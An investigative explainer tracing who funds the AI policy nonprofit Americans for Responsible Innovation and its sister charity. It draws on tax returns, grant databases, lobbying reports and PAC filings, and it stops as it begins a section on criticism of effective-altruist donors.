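# Who funds Americans for Responsible Innovation

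## ARI's two legal entities and what they must disclose

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington nonprofit that lobbies and advocates on artificial intelligence policy. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Under Secretary of the Army, and Eric Gastfriend, the founder of a health technology startup, set it up in late 2023 and launched it publicly on 6 March 2024. Its lobbying registration with the U.S. Senate took effect five days later. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) gives its purpose as helping US policymakers govern fast-moving technologies in a way that protects the public and leaves room for innovation. It lists ARI's fields of work as national security, current harms such as algorithmic bias, and emerging risks from more capable systems. ARI's first proposals borrowed from other regulated industries. According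 to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), they included an oversight board for AI audits, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors, and identity checks on customers who rent US cloud computing to train AI models. In September 2026, ARI expanded its work to state legislatures, and ARI's Giovanni Rocco announced a dozen new staff for the effort, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

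The money for this work comes through two corporations, Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd (ARI itself) and its partner, Center for Responsible Innovation Ltd (CRI). Neither has to disclose its donors publicly, so most of what outsiders know about the funding comes from the donors' own records or from what ARI chooses to publish.

### What each tax status allows

ARI is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation under the US tax code, and CRI is a 501(c)(3) charity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a report for Congress, describes the political activity each type is allowed. A charity may do limited lobbying but may not take part in election campaigns. A social welfare group may lobby without limit, and may also campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows lobbying to be such a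 group's only activity if the legislation relates to the group's purpose.

How much a charity may lobby depends on which test it uses. The IRS ordinarily considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, counting staff and volunteer time as well as money. A charity can instead choose the fixed spending limits in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*: 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, and so on, up to a ceiling of $1 million in lobbying. Under those limits, a charity that spent $950,000, roughly what CRI spent in 2024, could spend $167,500 of it on lobbying, but CRI reported no lobbying that year.

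Individual donors can take a tax deduction for gifts to CRI. Gifts to ARI are not deductible but can pay for lobbying. Private foundations have a stronger reason than individuals to give to CRI, because federal law taxes what they spend on lobbying. A wealthy family that wants to support ARI's work in Congress will therefore often need to give through something other than its foundation, such as its own 501(c)(4).

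According to *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, a web page about CRI by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI handles lobbying, advocacy and political activity, while CRI handles issue promotion, policy research and educational programmes. The two may share resources under a formal legal agreement, but by this account each spends the donations it receives only on its own activities. CRI received its tax exemption some months after ARI launched. *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd*, a profile of the charity by the software vendor Holdings, dates the IRS ruling to July 2024.

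### The overlap in the 2024 returns

Each entity files a Form 990, the public annual return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending, pay and assets. Siviq, a site that republishes these filings, has both 2024 returns, which list many of the same people.

| | ARI | CRI |
|---|---|---|
| Formed | 2023, Delaware | 2024, Delaware |
| Voting directors | Carson, Gastfriend, Thomas Adelson | Carson, Jennifer Bennett, Terence Hagans |
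| Carson's post | President, 10 hours a week, unpaid | President and treasurer, 5 hours a week, unpaid |
| Gastfriend's post | Executive director, 40 hours a week, paid | Executive director, 1 hour a week, unpaid |
| Chief of staff | Adam Pastrich, 40 hours a week, paid | Adam Pastrich, 1 hour a week, unpaid |
| Employees | 8 | 0 |
| Related to another organisation? | No | No |

One entry in the table, Gastfriend's seat on ARI's board, is an inference. ARI reported three voting directors, and Gastfriend is almost certainly one of them, because everyone else on its list except Carson and Adelson has a staff title. If so, Carson is the only person on both boards. CRI had no payroll in its first year and gave ARI's web address as its own. At the end of 2024, ARI owed CRI $110,283. Both organisations recorded the debt in their accounts without explaining how it arose.

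The last row can be consistent with ARI's website, which calls CRI its "sister organization", because "related" has a narrow tax meaning based on control. Sharing a president, mission or website is not enough. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024), two nonprofits are related if one controls the other or the same people control both. Control means the power to appoint or remove a majority of the board. One nonprofit also controls another if its directors, officers, employees or agents fill a majority of the other's board seats. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* adds that two nonprofits are "brother/sister" organisations when the same people make up a majority of both boards.

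Carson holds one of the three seats on each board, so the boards have no shared majority. Bennett and Hagans, who hold the other two seats at CRI, are not among the directors, officers and senior staff that ARI listed, so nothing in the returns makes CRI a subsidiary of ARI. Whether ARI is a subsidiary of CRI is less clear. If Gastfriend votes on ARI's board, two of ARI's three directors also held office at CRI, and a literal reading of the instructions would make ARI the subsidiary. This is an inference from two lists of names, not evidence of wrongdoing. The outside accounting firm that prepared both returns may have had facts about appointments, dates or voting rights that the form has no room for.

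The answer matters little to anyone looking for donors. A "yes" would have required each body to list the other on Schedule R and report certain transactions between them, but not to name any contributors.

### Why the returns do not name donors

Contributors are listed on another attachment, Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) generally require an entry for everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year, but the details required depend on the type of organisation. Since the Treasury rule covered in Inside Political Law's *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits* (2020), a 501(c)(4) such as ARI has had to report only the amounts, not the donors' names. It keeps the names in its own files, which the IRS can see if it examines the group.

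CRI must give the IRS its donors' names, though possibly not all of them. It described itself as a publicly supported charity in its first five years, and such a charity may leave out anyone who gave 2 per cent or less of the year's contributions. CRI took in $4,625,300 in 2024, so the cut-off was about $92,500.

The public cannot see contributors' names on either return. The IRS instructions leave the amounts open to inspection unless they would identify the contributor, but in the electronic copies of both returns, every contributor field on Schedule B is marked "RESTRICTED", including the amounts. A reader who wanted the amounts would have to ask ARI or CRI for an inspection copy.

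Schedule A of CRI's return gives some indication of how concentrated its funding was. Charities use this attachment to show that they have broad public support, and on it they subtract the part of each large gift that exceeds 2 per cent of total support. CRI subtracted $3,422,137, according to the copy at Siviq, so large donors must have supplied at least 73 per cent of its contributions in 2024. The form does not show who they were or how many there were.

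### Open Philanthropy and the bodies around it

The largest donor on record is Open Philanthropy, and its money can reach a recipient under several names. Most of it comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. The couple rely on Open Philanthropy to research causes and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

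Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. It explained the new name by its growing work for other donors, who had supplied over $100 million in 2024. Tuna says the organization began funding AI safety in 2015.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes it has supported. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and reducing the risks of advanced AI is one of its main concerns. Critics of ARI's funding have emphasized this connection, and Axios described Gastfriend as an effective altruist at the launch.

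The relevant entity for advocacy groups is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which now also uses the Coefficient Giving name. It is a 501(c)(4), so it can pay for lobbying that would incur a tax penalty if a private foundation funded it. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as a director, and shows that the fund spent $58.6 million in 2024.

### Tracing a gift from the donor's side

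A nonprofit that makes grants generally has to name the larger recipients in its own Form 990, even though those recipients can keep their donors' names private. CRI's return, for example, lists the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy organisation, as the recipient of $935,000. A large grant from the Action Fund to ARI should likewise appear in the Action Fund's return, with ARI's name and the amount.

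This is probably the firmest evidence an outsider can get, since an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, but it covers only some donors because individuals don't file such returns. It also arrives late. Gastfriend signed CRI's first return on 16 November 2025, for a year that began on 10 January 2024, so a grant made at the start of such a period can take 22 months to appear in a return.

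The payer's return may also not show who recommended a grant, because the payer can be an intermediary. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the company that employs most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself but recommends them to a sister charity or to outside partners such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which make the final decision and send the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also mentions donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants.

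A grant database avoids that problem because it lists grants under the funder who chose them. It is also quicker. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* promises most entries within a few months. But publication is voluntary. The databases hold the "vast majority" of grants, some entries combine several similar grants, and the funder may leave a grant out in rare cases, such as when the recipient works in a sensitive political or legal environment. An AI lobbying group might conceivably fall under that exception. There is no sign that any grant to ARI has been left out, but an outsider could not tell if one had. A missing entry is therefore only weak evidence that no grant exists.

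Recipients can also publish their donors' names, and ARI does this in part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names three organisations, Coefficient Giving among them, and several individuals. Of these routes, only this one regularly identifies individual donors, who have no public return or database to search. The list gives no amounts or dates, and it introduces the names with "including", so there may be others. It doesn't cover CRI's donors.

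The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* exempts contributors' names on annual returns from disclosure, but not names in an organisation's application for tax exemption. CRI's application might name early backers, if it listed any, but could not name later donors.

The press can report a gift long before it appears in any filing. In March 2024, more than a year before a return covering the launch could have been available, Axios reported that ARI's seed funding came from Carson and Gastfriend. But reporters mostly depend on what founders and donors tell them, and Axios gave no amounts. Press reports also go out of date. At the launch, Carson and Gastfriend said that individuals funded ARI, which fits the Axios account, but the supporters' list on ARI's website now begins with organisations.

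## The donors on record and what each gave

Only two gifts to ARI or CRI have a published amount, and both came from Open Philanthropy. Most of the other known donors appear on ARI's list of supporters, which doesn't give amounts. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* adds one more donor. Founders Pledge is a London-based nonprofit that encourages technology entrepreneurs to commit money to charity and advises them on where to give it.

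| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | ARI | $3,000,000 over two years | 2024 | General support | Grant database, payer's tax return |
| Open Philanthropy | CRI | $3,000,000 over two years | 2024 (inferred) | General support | Grant database |
| Inclusive Abundance Action | ARI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ARI's list |
| Omidyar Network | ARI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ARI's list |
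| Brad and Julie Carson | ARI | Unknown | By March 2024 (Brad Carson) | Seed funding | ARI's list, Axios |
| Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl | ARI | Unknown | By March 2024 (Gastfriend) | Seed funding | ARI's list, Axios |
| Steve Newman | ARI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ARI's list |
| Founders Pledge community | CRI | Unknown | Unknown | Policy research, coalition-building, education | Founders Pledge's list |

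### Open Philanthropy's two grants

Open Philanthropy recommended $3,000,000 over two years to ARI and the same to CRI. Both grants were for general support, so each recipient decides how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy classified both under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

Secondary listings date the grants to August 2024. Tax filings support the year but not the month. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) that paid ARI, reported the grant in its 2024 return. CRI's return, in the copy at Siviq, provides only indirect evidence: it shows exactly $1.5 million in pledges still to collect at the end of 2024, which is half of a $3 million grant. An August grant is also consistent with CRI's tax exemption, which dates from July.

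The Action Fund does not seem to have paid CRI. Kindora, a website for grant seekers that compiles funders' tax filings, lists 29 grants by the fund for that year, and none went to CRI. The grants total $16.8 million, which matches Kindora's figure for the fund's annual giving, so the list is probably complete. Another organization must have paid CRI, most likely one on the charitable side of Open Philanthropy's network.

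The grant to ARI was the second largest of the 29, after $6.4 million to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, and made up about 18 per cent of the total. It was also by far the largest grant to an AI group. The next largest, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, was $400,000.

Two-year grants made in August 2024 would have run until about August 2026. No renewal is on record, but the latest Action Fund return at ProPublica covers the year to December 2024, too early to show one. ARI's list uses the name Coefficient Giving, so ARI has edited the page since the name changed in November 2025, but the list could still include past donors. A lack of money is unlikely to have prevented a renewal, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the year before.

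### Why the Action Fund reported $2,948,728

The Action Fund reported a grant of $2,948,728 to ARI. The grant belongs to 2024, although Kindora labels it "2025". Kindora's figures for the same filing, with revenue of $83.2 million, expenses of $58.6 million and assets of $41.2 million, match those that ProPublica gives for the year ending December 2024.

The missing $51,272 probably comes from accounting for a payment due later. A nonprofit that promises money over several years usually records the later payments at their present value, which is a little below face value because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. Suppose that the Action Fund promised ARI two instalments of $1.5 million, a year apart. It would record the first in full and the second at a discount:

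- Amount recorded for the second instalment: $2,948,728 − $1,500,000 = $1,448,728
- Implied interest rate: $1,500,000 ÷ $1,448,728 − 1 = 3.5 per cent

That rate is believable, but this alone proves little. Two other general support grants on Kindora's list are better evidence. Each appears as a large sum in one year and a small one in the next.

| Recipient | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
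| California YIMBY | $2,977,361 | $22,639 | $3,000,000 |
| Open New York | $1,966,904 | $33,096 | $2,000,000 |

Both pairs add up to a round number of millions, to the dollar, as they would if the fund had discounted the grants. It would record each grant at slightly less than its full value, then add the difference the following year as the second payment fell due. Assuming equal instalments a year apart, the Open New York figures imply a discount rate of 3.4 per cent, close to ARI's. The California figures imply only 1.5 per cent, so that grant's second payment may have been smaller or earlier.

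The explanation is still an inference, because the filing does not break the ARI figure into instalments. If the inference is right, the Action Fund's return for 2025 should include a further $51,272 for ARI, either on its own line or as part of a larger sum.

### The other supporters ARI names

ARI lists Inclusive Abundance Action, an advocacy group in the "abundance" movement, first among its organisational donors. The movement wants government to make it easier to build things such as housing and energy infrastructure. The amount, date and purpose of the group's support are not public.

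The same is true of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Its foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, files public returns, and Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund* lists the foundation's largest recent grants, down to $250,000. Neither ARI nor CRI is on that list, but a typical gift would be too small to appear, since the foundation's median grant is $100,000. The money may also have come from a different Omidyar entity, since ARI's donor list gives only the network's name.

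The individual donors are Brad and Julie Carson, Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. The first two entries fit the Axios report that Carson and Gastfriend provided ARI's seed funding, but nothing public shows how much they gave then or whether they have given since. ARI does not describe Newman.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also states that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from entities outside the United States. As written, the rule would still allow gifts from people who made their money in technology and from foundations they set up.

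### The Founders Pledge recommendation

ARI says on its page that Founders Pledge recommends it for giving. Founders Pledge also lists CRI in a database of organisations that its community has funded since 2016. It describes the purpose of the funding as policy research, coalition-building and educational programming that helps turn AI governance ideas into policies for Congress. The entry doesn't include an amount or a date.

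The sums were probably modest, at least in the years with public figures. Kindora lists 50 grants that Founders Pledge Inc, the US charity, made in one year, from $88,000 to $8.9 million, and none went to ARI or CRI. Kindora labels that year 2025, but it may be 2024, as with the Action Fund. Neither group received any of the roughly $1.7 million that the Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks gave to ten projects in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. These sources would not show a smaller grant, a grant in another year or a gift that a member made directly.

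Open Philanthropy, ARI's largest donor, has also funded Founders Pledge. It lists general support grants to Founders Pledge of $1.5 million in 2020, $1 million in 2021 and $2.25 million in 2023, as well as $250,000 for a "Multiplier Initiative". Founders Pledge's recommendation of ARI is therefore not a fully independent second opinion, though it may have reached its view on the merits.

### Searches among other AI safety funders

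Two other prominent funders of AI safety work have published grant lists, and neither list includes ARI or CRI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers a round worth $34.3 million. Tallinn was willing to fund policy and advocacy groups in that round, with $1,635,000 due to go to the AI Policy Institute and $772,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The announcement includes only "most" of the final recommendations and covers a single year.

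The second is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on reducing catastrophic risks and makes grants of its own. Its US charity's 2024 return, in the copy at Siviq, lists five grants to US organisations. They add up to $455,128, the total Longview reported for such grants, so the list does not omit a grant to ARI or CRI that year. The return would not include gifts that Longview's clients made directly on its advice.

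### Which donors have ties to effective altruism

Coefficient Giving has the clearest tie to effective altruism. The best evidence is that, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it classed its support for Founders Pledge as part of its efforts at "growing and empowering the effective altruism community". That grant also ties Founders Pledge to the movement, although the members who gave to CRI may not share the movement's outlook. Among the individual donors, the evidence is about Gastfriend, whom Axios described as an effective altruist when ARI launched.

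Omidyar Network describes its policy aims as competition, privacy, safety, inclusion, consumer protection, workers' rights and openness. The AI-related grants on Kindora's list match those aims and include $405,859 to the Partnership on AI, $300,000 to the Data & Society Research Institute and $250,000 for an AFL-CIO technology institute. Neither the aims nor the grants suggest a tie to effective altruism.

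Neither ARI's list nor the grant records contain evidence tying Inclusive Abundance Action, the Carsons, Mehl or Newman to effective altruism. They may still have private sympathies that such documents would not show. The description "effective altruist money" is documented for ARI's largest known donor and one of its founders, but it is a guess when applied to the whole list.

### Open Philanthropy's share of 2024 contributions

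ARI and CRI together reported $9.86 million in contributions on their 2024 returns. If both counted their Open Philanthropy grants in full that year, those grants, totalling $6 million, made up about 61 per cent of the contributions.

| | Contributions in 2024 | Open Philanthropy grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | about $5.2 million | $3 million | 57% |
| CRI | $4.6 million | $3 million | 65% |
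| Both | $9.86 million | $6 million | 61% |

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If each group had counted only a first instalment of $1.5 million, the combined share would be about 30 per cent. The higher figure is more likely to be right. Under the usual accounting rules, a nonprofit counts an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, even if some of the cash comes later. CRI's $1.5 million in uncollected pledges is consistent with this. The Action Fund recorded almost the whole $3 million as a 2024 grant to ARI, which suggests that it attached no conditions that would have made ARI wait to count the money.

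The 61 per cent is a share of what the two groups booked in one year. It overstates Open Philanthropy's share of the cash received in 2024, because half of its money had probably not arrived yet. At CRI, for example, contributions minus uncollected pledges came to $3,125,300. An Open Philanthropy payment of $1.5 million would be 48 per cent of that.

By the same calculation, about $2.2 million of ARI's 2024 contributions came from other donors. The supporters on ARI's list may have given much of it, but the list is undated and incomplete, so nobody outside ARI can tell how much each gave.

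### CRI's other large donors

The $3,422,137 that CRI subtracted on Schedule A, its public-support test, allows a closer look at its donors. The threshold for each donor was $92,621, or 2 per cent of total support of $4,631,047. Adding the threshold back once for each large donor gives their combined gifts, but the form does not reveal how many there were. The possible answers begin as follows:

| Number of large donors | Their combined gifts |
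|---|---|
| 1 | $3,514,758 |
| 2 | $3,607,379 |
| 3 | $3,700,000 |
| 4 | $3,792,621 |
| 5 | $3,885,242 |

The series could include up to 12 donors without the gifts exceeding everything CRI received. The gifts add up to a round total, exact to the dollar, only if there are three donors. Large donors tend to give round sums, so three is by far the most likely number.

The same arithmetic works on Longview's 2024 return. Siviq's copy shows total support of $10,007,719, which puts the threshold at $200,154. It also shows $99,846 in gifts above the threshold. The threshold and the excess add up to exactly $300,000, presumably one donor's gift.

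If Open Philanthropy's $3 million was one of CRI's three large gifts, the other two donors gave $700,000 between them. Each must have given more than $92,621, so neither can have given more than about $607,000. The count of two other donors is inferred from the round total. Even if that inference is wrong, as long as CRI counted the $3 million in full, at least one other donor gave more than $92,621, and the other donors above that amount gave at least $607,379 together. Nothing in the form indicates who they were. They may not be on ARI's list of supporters, which covers only gifts to ARI.

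Schedule A could also omit a large gift, because the charity leaves out of this calculation any gift from a government body or another publicly supported charity, whatever its size. Community foundations and the sponsors of donor-advised funds are often publicly supported charities. After the apparent $300,000 gift, Longview's return shows another $9.7 million in contributions, which must have come from at least 49 donors below the threshold, from charities whose gifts are left out, or from some mixture of the two.

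If three donors gave CRI $3.7 million, the equivalent remainder is $925,300. At least ten donors below the threshold would have been needed to give that much, or a single public charity could have given all of it. The remainder would probably include any money from Founders Pledge Inc, because it operated a donor-advised fund, according to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*. It might also include gifts made to CRI through similar funds elsewhere.

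But the exception cannot have covered Open Philanthropy's grant. If CRI had left out $3 million, or even a first instalment of $1.5 million, its remaining contributions would have been smaller than the $3,422,137 it reported. CRI's accountants must therefore have treated the payer as an ordinary donor subject to the threshold. This suggests the payer was a private foundation such as Good Ventures, although money passed through a public charity can also count as the original donor's if that donor earmarked it for CRI.

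## How the budget grew and what it pays for

ARI spent $23,064 in late 2023 and about $2.6 million in 2024. CRI spent just under $1 million in 2024, its first year. The figures below come from copies of their Form 990 returns at Siviq.

| | ARI, Sept–Dec 2023 | ARI, 2024 | CRI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $501,673 | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
| Spending | $23,064 | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Surplus | $478,609 | $2,652,341 | $3,676,715 |
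| Pledges still to collect at year-end | $0 | $3,100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Cash and savings at year-end | $496,629 | $265,428 | $2,566,432 |
| Net assets without donor restrictions | $478,609 | $30,427 | $2,176,715 |

The tenfold rise in ARI's income overstates its growth, because the first return covers only four months. ARI had no paid staff in that period, and Gastfriend, then its only director, worked full time without pay. Donations totaled $500,100, so Carson and Gastfriend gave at most that much in seed money before 2024. The two Open Philanthropy grants probably account for most of the 2024 income.

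The 2025 accounts are likely to appear late. With the usual six-month extension, both returns were due in mid-November 2026, and in June 2026 Siviq still listed 2024 as ARI's latest year. Gastfriend signed ARI's first return in April 2025, more than 15 months after the period it covers. The available evidence of growth since 2024 is in lobbying reports, hiring and election filings.

### Why ARI's surplus was not spare cash

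ARI had a $2.65 million surplus in 2024 only because it counted as income $3.1 million that donors had promised but not yet paid by the end of the year. Without those pledges, its income was $2,144,469, about $448,000 less than it spent. That shortfall used up almost all the money left over from 2023.

The return lists the $3.1 million as net assets "with donor restrictions". A restriction can limit what a nonprofit spends money on or when it can spend it. This one is more likely about timing, because the restricted amount equals the uncollected pledges to the dollar and Open Philanthropy gave its grant for general support. CRI's restricted $1.5 million also equals its uncollected pledges to the dollar.

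ARI's cash and savings of $265,428 would have covered about five weeks of spending at the average 2024 rate. It also owed $173,390 in bills and accrued costs and $110,283 to CRI, which together were more than it had in the bank. If a large payment from a donor had arrived late, ARI might have had to borrow, delay its bills or cut costs.

At least one donor besides Open Philanthropy still had money to pay at the end of 2024. Even if Open Philanthropy had paid none of its $3 million grant to ARI by then, someone else owed at least $100,000. If it had already paid half, as the discount in the Action Fund's return suggests, other donors owed $1.6 million.

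Open Philanthropy was unlikely to default outright, given the Action Fund's $41.2 million in assets. The bigger risk was that donors would not renew their funding. At the 2024 rate of spending, $3.1 million would last a little over 14 months, until about March 2026.

### What ARI spent in 2024

Just over half of ARI's spending went on its own staff, according to the return at Siviq.

| Item | Amount | Share |
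|---|---|---|
| Pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $1,353,285 | 52% |
| Outside lobbyists | $467,500 | 18% |
| Other consultants and contractors | $461,317 | 18% |
| Legal fees | $81,917 | 3% |
| Everything else | $228,109 | 9% |

The fees of Navigators Global ($240,000) and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid ($227,500) add up to ARI's entire outside lobbying bill. The third-largest contractor was the law firm DLA Piper, which received $118,000 for advocacy and policy consulting. ARI probably included that in the $263,197 it reported for "advocacy & policy" under other consultants. It also spent $96,000 on communications contractors.

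ARI also divides the same spending by purpose. Advocacy and lobbying cost $1,361,479, policy research $542,431, and communications and coalition-building $179,970. The remaining $508,248 went to management and fundraising.

Four people received about four-fifths of the staff budget:

| Name | Post | 2024 pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Douglass Calidas | Senior vice-president of government affairs | $463,054 |
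| Satya Thallam | Senior vice-president of government affairs, from May | $268,711 |
| Eric Gastfriend | Executive director | $260,860 |
| Adam Pastrich | Chief of staff, from June | $102,711 |

Carson, the president, was unpaid. The two highest-paid employees, Calidas and Thallam, were ARI's registered lobbyists. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Thallam had worked for the White House budget office and a Senate committee.

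Siviq calculates that ARI's top salary was higher than the top salary at 94 per cent of similar nonprofits. ARI reports in its return that an independent expert compared its pay with pay at groups with similar missions, budgets and sizes, and that its board approved the recommended ranges. The latest review took place in April 2025, after the year covered by the table.

### CRI and the Aspen Institute grant

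CRI spent $935,000 of its $954,332, or 98 per cent, on a single grant to the Aspen Institute. The rest was $15,000 in programme fees and $4,332 in office and accounting costs.

Siviq's copy of the return gives the grant's purpose as "general support", but a note in the same return indicates that the money was specifically for events. CRI checked Aspen's proposal to make sure that the money would serve only charitable purposes, and its representatives attended the events. These were presumably for policymakers, because CRI describes its only programme that year as nonpartisan education about AI for policymakers.

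Aspen had probably not received all the money by the end of the year. CRI owed exactly $500,000 in unpaid bills, while its costs apart from the grant came to $19,332. Most of the $500,000 must therefore have been owed to Aspen, unless CRI owed money for something it had not recorded as an expense.

Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation* credits CRI and ARI jointly with an AI policy forum and letters to Congress supporting AI safety work at NIST, the federal standards agency. CRI had no paid employees in 2024, so ARI's staff or CRI's three volunteers probably did most of this work. Donations to CRI that year mainly paid for the Aspen events and for work in later years.

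CRI ended 2024 with almost ten times as much cash as ARI. Because a charity may lobby only within limits, CRI could not freely spend that money on ARI's lobbying bills, but it could pay for research and education that ARI would otherwise have funded.

### The $110,283 that ARI owed CRI

Neither return explains why ARI owed CRI money. ARI had the staff, so under a resource-sharing agreement one would expect CRI to owe ARI for the staff's time.

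CRI is unlikely to have earned the money by selling services to ARI, because it reported no income except contributions and interest. ARI may instead have received a donation meant for CRI and not yet passed it on, or CRI may have lent ARI cash or paid some of its bills. The amount is not round, which is weak evidence for a running balance of shared costs rather than a single loan or gift.

The sum was under 3 per cent of CRI's assets but equal to about 42 per cent of ARI's cash and savings. If it was a loan or an advance, CRI was helping ARI when it had little cash. The 2025 returns should show whether ARI repaid it.

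### Lobbying spending since 2024

Adding up federal lobbying reports can count the same money twice. An organisation with its own lobbyists must report its total lobbying costs each quarter, including the fees it pays to outside firms. Those firms report the same fees as income in their own filings. ARI's total should therefore include the firms' fees.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July to September 2024. The report lists Calidas and Thallam as the lobbyists and covers lobbying on AI governance and the 2025 budget for the Commerce Department and related agencies.

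Legis1, a political data service, gives a longer-term total of $2.81 million since April 2024, without a breakdown by year. Its article dates from March 2026 or later, so the total probably covers the seven quarters through December 2025. Legis1 also lists fees for three outside firms, which differ from ARI's tax return in one important respect.

| Firm | ARI's 2024 tax return | Legis1's total |
|---|---|---|
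| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | $227,500 | $600,000 |
| Navigators Global | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| Mindset Advocacy | Not listed | $240,000 |
| Total | $467,500 | $980,000 |

Navigators is very unlikely to have earned less over the longer period than in 2024 alone, unless ARI paid it a large sum before April. Legis1 may have swapped its figures for Navigators and Mindset, since the $240,000 it lists for Mindset is exactly what ARI reported paying Navigators. ARI probably hired Mindset later, because the other two firms account for all of ARI's outside lobbying fees in 2024.

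Legis1 also does not say whether its $2.81 million comes only from ARI's own reports or adds in the firms' filings. If it comes only from ARI's reports, spending averaged about $400,000 a quarter over seven quarters. If it counts the firms' $980,000 twice, the true total was $1.83 million, or about $260,000 a quarter. Both averages are above the $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024, so lobbying spending probably grew, but possibly not by much. Adding the firms' fees to the $2.81 million would be right only if ARI had wrongly left them out of its reports.

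ARI has since hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* took effect on 19 November 2025 and lists two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, who had both worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and the Senate Commerce Committee. Legis1 reports that they had no congressional experience and dates the hiring to January 2026. These discrepancies are another reason to treat Legis1's figures as approximate.

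### Staff growth and the need for new money

ARI had no employees in 2023 and eight in 2024. In September 2026, it announced a dozen new staff for its state-level work, more people than it employed in 2024.

The 2024 pledges could not have paid for this expansion, because they would have run out about six months before the announcement even if spending had not grown. ARI must have raised substantial new money after 2024, unless CRI took over a large part of its costs. No public record shows the size or source of that money.

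### ARI PAC

ARI also has a political action committee, ARI PAC, which gives money to candidates for Congress. ProPublica's *Americans For Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (Ari Pac)* lists Gastfriend as treasurer and shows that the committee filed its founding statement on 11 December, probably in 2024.

Federal law bars corporations, including nonprofit ones such as ARI, from giving their own money to federal candidates. A PAC like ARI PAC gives to candidates from a separate account, funded by voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each person. ARI may pay the PAC's running costs, but it cannot put its own money, including its grant from Open Philanthropy, into that account.

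The PAC is small beside ARI. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives these figures for 1 January to 3 June 2026:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on 1 January | $19,530 |
| Receipts | $163,343 |
| Contributions to candidates and other committees | $107,000 |
| Operating costs | $2,277 |
| Cash on 3 June | $73,596 |

Individuals gave $162,500 of the receipts, and the other $843 was a refund or rebate of operating costs. Given the $5,000 limit, the PAC must have had about 30 or more donors.

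Unlike ARI, a PAC has to name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. The report lists gifts from 14 May to 3 June, when four people gave $5,000 each. They were a research scientist at the software company Adobe, a self-employed trader, a technical staff member at the AI developer Anthropic, and another at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trader had already given $5,000 that year, so the PAC marked the second gift for a refund. ARI's ban on corporate money does not cover gifts from companies' employees.

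In the same three weeks, the PAC gave a total of $20,000 to 12 campaigns and committees, divided almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. That included $2,500 to Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, and $2,000 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. These contributions are separate from the much larger election spending of Public First, a political group that Carson helped found.

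## The dispute over ARI's donors and its answers

Critics of AI safety funding mainly charge that a few donors linked to effective altruism set the agenda of the groups they support, and that the money serves Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Most of these critics do not mention ARI, so their charges apply to it only as far as its own donors and conduct fit the description.

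### The charge that effective altruist donors set the agenda

The press connected ARI with effective altruism before its public launch. In October 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital, most of them with ties to the movement. The article named ARI as one of the groups and noted that Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard. Matsakis placed two of the other groups in a single ideological tradition, concerned mainly with AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on the planet, and argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside that "bubble".

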